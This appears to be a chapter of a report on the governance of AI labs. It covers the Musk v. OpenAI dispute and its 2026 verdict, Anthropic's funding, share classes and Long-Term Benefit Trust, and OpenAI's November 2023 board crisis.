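Brockman's private notes from these months became the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (benefit corporation). He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned it into a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He expected that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. Elsewhere he wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions".

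Musk argues that his co-founders deceived him. He says they assured him after his September ultimatum that they wanted to keep the nonprofit while secretly planning a company, and that he kept paying OpenAI's rent because he believed them.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes more of the notes and gives a different explanation. According to OpenAI, the founders were deciding whether to accept Musk's terms for committing to the nonprofit, and Brockman thought it would be dishonest to accept them and then change course. In the next lines of the entry, he wrote that he wanted to tell Musk instead that the founders had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. He also wrote in the notes that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

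OpenAI also showed that Musk's lawyers had quoted selectively. Their filing said that he had insisted on an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes of that September call, Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to an essentially philanthropic venture that was also a benefit corporation or an ordinary company.

The longer extracts make it less likely that Brockman had already settled on a plan to deceive Musk. They also show that Musk did not object in principle to a for-profit. But they do not clear Brockman entirely, because at the end of January 2018, nearly three months after writing that he really wanted a company, he told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case, ruled that someone could read the notes as evidence that Brockman intended to deceive, and left a jury to decide whether that reading was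 right.

### Musk leaves

The founders looked for other ways to raise money over the winter, including selling digital tokens to the public in an "initial coin offering". OpenAI says that Musk supported this at first, but at the end of January 2018 he wrote that everyone involved would lose their credibility. He said that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and complained about its management and weak board.

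Musk then backed a proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Tesla could have given the lab a large budget immediately, but the researchers did not want to work there. Sutskever and Brockman had also pointed out that Tesla's directors owed a duty to its shareholders, which could conflict with OpenAI's mission. Brockman and the others considered removing Musk from the board but decided against it.

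Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. He told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but he kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020. In December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 and kept it under the nonprofit's control. Early investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, according to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026).

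An investor who put in $10 million under that cap could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders expected to happen if they built AGI.

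An OpenAI representative later testified that the company's total cap on returns was above $250 billion, and that the nonprofit would receive only the returns beyond that level. Musk calls the cap illusory for that reason. Altman told him in 2022 that, besides capping returns, the structure let the board cancel all the equity if safety required it.

### Why the staff needed shares

The new company also let OpenAI compete for researchers. A nonprofit cannot give its employees a stake that grows with its success, whereas Google engineers received shares on top of their salaries. OpenAI LP could give its staff a share of its future profits, capped like the investors' returns. Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that start-ups usually rely on the chance of very high gains to attract people large technology companies also want. A cap makes that offer less attractive, although a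 high enough cap costs recruits little in practice.

OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. The nonprofit kept formal control, but staff now worked for an organisation where they could become rich. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

Sutskever and Brockman had already seen how the prospect of shares could affect their judgement. In their September 2017 email to Musk and Altman, they admitted they had not pressed the question of control because they thought their equity was "good enough". They compared themselves to AI experts who ignore safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI.

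### Microsoft's first billion

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with a right to as much as $20 billion in profits. Microsoft had given OpenAI discounted computing since 2016, and talks about a larger deal began soon after Musk left the board. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's large donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project to gather machine learning talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

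The 2019 deal gave Microsoft a share of profits and an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source that model. Microsoft would also build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and become the only supplier of cloud computing to both the company and the nonprofit.

Weiss considers such side benefits a basic weakness of profit caps. A large technology company may invest mainly to get early access to technology or to sell its own services, and a cap on investment returns limits neither. Weiss also argues that caps may hurt safety by making investors more cautious about money. Investors who can gain little from the company's distant future have less reason to accept lower profits now for the sake of stricter safeguards.

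Microsoft's later investments had lower caps on returns relative to the money it put in. It invested $2 billion in 2021, with returns capped at $12 billion, and in January 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion, with returns capped at $60 billion. The $60 billion cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

OpenAI became less open in the same period. It released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through paid access. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". A few months later, several senior staff left and went on to found Anthropic.

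### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk founded a competing lab, xAI, in 2023. He first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed a federal one in August. The federal case grew to 26 claims, but the judge dismissed many, and Musk dropped others, including fraud, shortly before the trial.

Musk's two remaining claims against OpenAI were that it had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for a particular charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping to break the trust. He asked for as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a return to nonprofit status, according to Fortune (2026).

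OpenAI argued that Musk could not sue as a donor because he had given through Y Combinator's charity and through funds that legally owned the money before passing it on. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026, partly because accepting it would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce. When she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she had called it a "toss-up" whether there was a trust at all, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

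The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and the jury heard more than 20 witnesses. Musk told the jurors that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman testified that Musk had abandoned OpenAI and failed to keep his promises, and that the founders had never wanted one person to control AGI. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman also objected to giving anyone "full and absolute control".

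Neither Altman nor Musk was an ideal witness for his own side. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Altman admitted to having told "the occasional lie" and that five witnesses described him as dishonest. It also reports that Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, did not support Musk's account of the founding commitments.

### Why the verdict left the main question open

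On 18 May 2026, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jurors deliberated for about two hours.

*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the time limit for suing was three years. Musk had to show that he had not known, and had no good reason to know, about the alleged wrong before August 2021. He testified that he understood its full extent only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing its $10 billion investment. OpenAI answered that it had announced the capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment in 2019. Altman had also sent Musk the company's proposed terms in August 2018, and Musk made his comment about Microsoft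 in 2020. But nothing in the evidence shows that Altman told him the size of the cap or how much OpenAI had moved out of the nonprofit.

The jury answered only two of the eight questions on its form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). It did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk himself had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival AI business.

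Murray and Andhov see the outcome as a sign that it is hard to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. Musk had enough money for a long lawsuit and had been on the board, but he still lost because he sued too late. California's attorney general, the other obvious enforcer, declined to join his suit and instead negotiated with OpenAI over its 2025 restructuring.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its answer. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a ruling on an appeal.

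## Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, and how is their company funded and governed?

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020, and a group of colleagues left around the same time to start Anthropic with him. Several had built GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had begun selling access to that summer. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, so it could issue shares to investors and staff without the conversion OpenAI had gone through. But like the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, they still needed very large sums from investors they did not want in control.

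### Why they left

When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, it thanked him for his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. It said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and Altman wished them well. The announcement did not mention a disagreement, but companies rarely do in such statements. OpenAI's forecast about products proved wrong, as Anthropic's revenue shows.

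The founders have explained their reasons in interviews, mostly years after leaving. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that his group at OpenAI believed models would keep improving with more compute, but that scale alone would not make them safe. Benjamin Mann, who also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, said on Lenny's Podcast in 2025 that the group had felt safety was not OpenAI's top priority when it had to choose. These accounts are first-hand, but both men now compete with OpenAI for customers and staff and benefit from a reputation for caution.

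Commercial strategy was probably part of the dispute, but the best-known explanation, that the group left in protest at Microsoft's influence, is second-hand. The Financial Times reported in May 2021, citing people familiar with the split, that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's 2019 investment. Amodei, the most senior person who left, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had not left over the Microsoft deal or over commercialisation, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He did say that there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal.

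There is more direct evidence for distrust of OpenAI's leaders as a reason for leaving. In 2025, Amodei discussed the departure with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz and said that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and sincere, and that people who work for a dishonest leader end up contributing to something bad. Sutskever's sworn testimony also points to a power struggle. In October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about a memo on Altman that he had written for OpenAI's board. He wrote in it that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. But he wrote the memo in 2023, nearly three years after the split, and he was one of the people whose authority over research had been at stake.

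Amodei told Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The founders did this by running a frontier lab themselves. His explanation fits the other evidence, including Sutskever's. It also makes the founders' reasons for leaving hard to separate, because a researcher who doubts a leader's honesty has little reason to rely on that leader's promises about safety.

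### Tallinn, FTX and the first venture capital

Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. That was almost as much as OpenAI's donors had given in five years. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also among the main donors to research on the dangers of AI. Investing in Anthropic let them support a lab they considered careful and still expect a return.

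Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round in April 2022. The round raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from his companies. Bankman-Fried said he cared about AI safety, but Amodei told Kantrowitz that he had noticed enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

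The lawyers who took over FTX had to raise cash for its customers and other creditors, and the Anthropic shares were among its best assets. They sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million in March 2024, with an Abu Dhabi investment company as the largest buyer, and the rest for about $450 million by that June. The sales raised more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, at a price that valued all of Anthropic at roughly $18 billion. The shares carried no votes, so the sales did not give the buyers voting power over the lab.

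The venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in Anthropic in May 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created Class T stock for its trust when this round closed. The founders therefore had the stock in place before the largest investors arrived.

### Amazon, Google and the later rounds

Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and added $4 billion in November 2024. Google had bought a stake earlier and had invested more than $3 billion by early 2025. Court documents the New York Times obtained in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seat.

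Anthropic's funding rounds then grew quickly, from $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion to $30 billion in February 2026 at $380 billion. A round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Banks were also competing to lend to Anthropic, and its $2.5 billion credit line from 2025 was due to grow to more than $10 billion.

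A supplier that invests in Anthropic can gain even without voting rights. If the lab succeeds, the supplier's shares in it rise in value. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from its Anthropic investments in a single quarter of 2025. Much of the money also comes back as sales. In November 2025, when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, twice their combined maximum investment.

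Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips, which compete with Nvidia's. Anthropic is a demanding customer that trains on both Amazon's and Google's chips. Its engineers help find faults in them, and its success reassures other buyers. All three cloud companies also sell access to Claude to their own customers. A voting seat would add little to these benefits and could draw scrutiny from competition regulators. The companies also have a separate influence as suppliers, since Anthropic can replace a shareholder more easily than several data centres.

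### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing holders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. The Associated Press, which reported these figures, called the sale the biggest initial public offering ever. The buyers received a little over 5% of the company.

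Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had spent very little of the money it had raised, still held $131 billion, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But its computing commitments were several times larger.

The founders control the company but own a relatively small share of it. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million non-voting shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which can give to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. Those shares make up about 5% of the company and were worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

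### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it first filed on 26 October, divides votes and profits among five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but together no more than 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
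| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

A Class N share normally turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had, but they would share the same 49.9% with everyone else.

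The founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share, so any four of them control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The seven are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Mann is not among them, although people often call him a co-founder, according to the prospectus. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders, so public shareholders could decide the issue.

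The 50.1% does not shrink when Anthropic issues more stock or the founders give away their shares. It ends when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. But Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Far fewer companies let outsiders with no financial stake in the company choose most of the board.

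### A majority with an empty seat

The trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of the others, the Amodei siblings, and preferred stockholders elected the third, Razavi. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders' votes now decide all three of these seats. The listing therefore moved control of Razavi's seat from investors to the founders and left the trust's four seats unchanged.

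The trust gained a majority of the board in April 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but lost it in May when the software executive Jay Kreps resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong (loops, 2026), reports that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so for more than four months he and the two other shareholder-elected directors could have outvoted the trust's appointees.

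An earlier version of the charter also limited the trust's majority. According to loops, certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, required approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. A bare majority chosen by the trust would have fallen just short of 61%, since four of seven directors is 57% and three of five is 60%.

Because the trust alone can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent committees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power over the board allows a manager to sit on a committee that would otherwise have to be independent.

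### Who could remove the trust before the listing

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes this as a safeguard for stockholders. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the trustees gained experience and the company's technology became more powerful.

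The lawyers did not give the numbers there. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-written and therefore weak source, puts the threshold at 75% of the votes until November 2025. Non-voting preferred stock was excluded, so most of Amazon's and Google's holdings would not have counted. Separate majorities of founders and preferred shareholders offered an alternative route. A threshold of 85%, reported in 2026, would fit the rising scale the lawyers described, but the exact figure is less certain than the principle.

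loops looked for the override in the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026 and did not find one. The charter did allow the conversion of the trust's stock into ordinary shares, but only if the trust agreed and supermajorities of several share classes did too. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also referred to a private voting agreement, which might bind the trustees when they choose directors. On 22 October, four days before the prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

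### Who can overrule it now

With their new share, the founders can block any supermajority of the general votes. If the threshold were 85%, they would also need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach it.

Mowshowitz thinks employees can join the founders in overruling the trust, probably through the Class E shares. Stokel-Walker describes the rules more loosely, as requiring substantial agreement from several parties. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors to the people who run and staff the lab. That protects the trust from an outside shareholder who wants faster profits, but protects it less in a dispute between the trustees and a popular management, when an independent body would matter most.

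Employees have their own stake in such a dispute. Their Class E shares have no economic value, but much of their wealth is in other Anthropic stock, which could lose value during a long pause in releases. But many joined because of the company's stated mission, and they may know more about a model's dangers than any trustee. Their vote could therefore restrain the founders as well as help them.

If too many founders leave, Class F will lapse, while the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so even an investor who bought most of the stock could not replace all of those directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as they stay and the trust to run it after that.

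Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some protection against a takeover. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains this with Musk's takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but he offered so much more than the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests against the price, though there is no agreed way to measure a benefit to humanity.

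### What the trustees have done

Most of the trust's known actions are appointments. Its trustees chose Kreps in 2024, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 and Narasimhan in 2026. loops infers by elimination that they also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell form the board's safety and risk committee. Fan and Nguyen had proposed that the law require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee, and Anthropic set one up without such a law.

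The trustees also choose their own successors, who serve one-year terms. The founders helped select the first five, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. By October 2026 the members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security analyst; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

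The four trustees are experienced people whose reputations do not depend on Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to disagree with its managers. But none of them made a career in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The trustees may therefore have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

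The trust has no direct authority over releases, although Anthropic described it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI when announcing Bernanke's appointment. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no role in daily management or in setting strategy. They can advise the company and change its directors. In 2026 they reportedly advised it on the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Because management isn't bound by the trustees' advice, this is stronger evidence that they are consulted on releases than that they can control them.

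Before the listing, the charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes this was meant to give the trustees time to act through their directors. It is less clear who has authority over an ordinary release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

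### The charge that the trust is powerless

In a 2024 post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety promises, argued that nobody could judge the stockholders' failsafe without knowing how large a supermajority it required. He added that Amazon and Google might own so much of the company that a few profit-minded investors could reach that threshold. Fortune (2026) covered a comparison of several companies' guardians by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter, who also hold that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

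This worry has since partly weakened. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, and no group of outside investors can now outvote the founders on general matters. Stein-Perlman also withdrew part of another objection. In *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, he had worried about a clause that lets large, long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement in court. An independent person told him that the clause was normal under Delaware law and would matter only if the trustees broke the rules. Stein-Perlman had not checked this himself.

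He was also unhappy with how little the trustees had used their power. They had not filled the seat left by the director Luke Muehlhauser, and two years later they were slow to replace Kreps. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a harsher post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that at least one director chosen by the trust had shown no visible interest in extreme risks from AI. Anthropic can fairly answer that the trustees have since appointed most of the board and that a director can learn about these risks. But the trustees have never publicly opposed the founders on a decision that would cost the company a great deal of money, so their independence still depends largely on their character. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

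In the comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, one reader doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions in a company that might really pause for months or years. But the investors may have thought a long pause was unlikely, so their investment doesn't prove that they could prevent one. Another commenter thought that Anthropic's board probably had much less practical power than its employees and leaders. If so, even a trust that nobody could remove might achieve little against the staff's wishes, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023.

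## Can OpenAI's nonprofit overrule its investors and staff?

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, as they had the legal right to do. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had agreed to leave the board. The board gave way largely because staff threatened to leave together. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and has had clearer powers over safety since October 2025, but the new terms don't stop staff from leaving together.

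### What the board could do

OpenAI ran its business through a capped-profit company, which the nonprofit's directors controlled completely. The directors chose their own successors, so no investor or employee could vote them out. Fried and Reiter (2026) conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors' only obligation was to the nonprofit's mission of building safe AGI that benefits all of humanity. The company had warned investors that this mission came before any duty to make a profit, and had advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation."

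The board had six members. Altman, Brockman (its chair) and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. OpenAI's rules barred independent directors from owning a stake in the company, so these three would not lose money if it shrank or closed.

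### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Altman in a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and from the board. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest the same day. Microsoft held 49% of the capped-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

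The board's announcement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati, but privately pressed for Altman's return. Other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return.

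OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating with the directors too. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but the staff had good reason to hear it as a warning about their jobs and shares.

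On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. They wrote to the staff that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman, together with colleagues, would join it to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft's Kevin Scott later promised publicly to match the pay of OpenAI employees who followed them.

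By Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

The board gave in on Wednesday 22 November. Altman became chief executive again, and every director except D'Angelo stepped down. Two new directors joined D'Angelo, and Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings. The outgoing directors won some concessions. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what had happened.

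### Was the dismissal about safety?

Fried and Reiter, relying largely on press reports, think that safety was at least part of the reason. Some directors thought Altman was releasing products too quickly and telling them too little. The board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

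WilmerHale, however, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the firm's review. The new board had commissioned the review and had an interest in moving past the crisis, but the old board's statement was also about Altman's honesty.

Later testimony supports the view that trust was central. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that much of the material in his memo against Altman had come from Murati, an executive who also signed the letter demanding Altman's return. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, former directors testified that Altman had misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

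The two explanations overlap, because the board knew about OpenAI's models mainly through its managers. If directors couldn't trust what the chief executive told them, they couldn't judge whether a model was safe, even if no particular model worried them. But they told the staff very little of this at the time, which gave the staff no reason to side with the board.

### Why the staff could defeat the board

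OpenAI's directors could choose its chief executive, but they could not make employees work for that person. The staff's threat to resign was believable mostly because Microsoft offered hundreds of them the same work with the same colleagues and leaders. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a job, unvested shares and access to computing power. OpenAI's staff had a new sponsor within two days, while DeepMind's founders had spent years looking for one that could support them outside Google.

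Microsoft was also OpenAI's only cloud supplier. If the staff had left, the directors would have had to rebuild the lab on computers rented from the company that had just hired its researchers. Sutskever testified in 2025 that one alternative raised that weekend was a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI, and that he had opposed it. The merger would also have needed those same employees to cooperate.

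The staff also had money at stake. According to press reports from the time, Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and employees were waiting to sell some of their shares. If the company had collapsed, they would have had nothing to sell. The sale went ahead in early 2024. A 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, which Fried and Reiter cite, calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about a company's social mission.

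The order of events suggests that the staff mattered more than the investors. Investors pressed the board from Friday onwards, but on Sunday it appointed Shear and defended its decision. It gave way only after the staff's letter. But the staff's threat depended on an investor's offer, so we can't fully separate the influence of the two groups. The 700 signatures also don't prove that 700 people would have moved to Microsoft. Signing a letter is easy when almost every colleague has signed it, and refusing may even be risky. The directors could not know how many people were bluffing, and they would have lost the lab if even half of the signatories were serious.

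The board still had the legal power to refuse when it agreed to bring Altman back. Four directors remained, and even without Sutskever, the other three could have kept Altman out. They would have kept control of a company that had a mission and very valuable models but almost no staff.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and staff all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Because nobody can dismiss them and they have no financial stake, they may harm both investors and their own cause. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, is the only company Fried and Reiter know of that used such guardians before OpenAI.

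When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever controlled finances and operations. For about two decades, the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

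Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months, though the boycott may not explain the whole drop. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Unilever separated from its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner imposed a term limit that forced out the board's chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. The former directors have gone to court over these changes.

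Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors removed Altman, but he returned to lead the company and most of them left the board. Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded leaders, later left and founded competitors. Gioino notes that neither company adopted guardians of its own. Other safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024.

The comparison shows that guardians can fail badly, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two cases, and they disclose that Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. OpenAI's investors narrowly avoided harm, and the company's value rose roughly tenfold between the 2023 tender offer and June 2026. Murati and Sutskever might have left eventually even without the crisis.

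Unilever defeated the Ben & Jerry's directors with rights it had kept as owner, while OpenAI's directors had all the rights but lost because employees could leave. Fried and Reiter prefer to let a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's structure did. But in 2023, OpenAI's investors got what they wanted within a week without that power.

### The terms of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation without profit caps, and the nonprofit would be one large shareholder among several. Investors wanted the caps gone, and the Japanese group SoftBank had made their removal a condition of new funding. But the nonprofit could not give up control without approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in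 May 2025.

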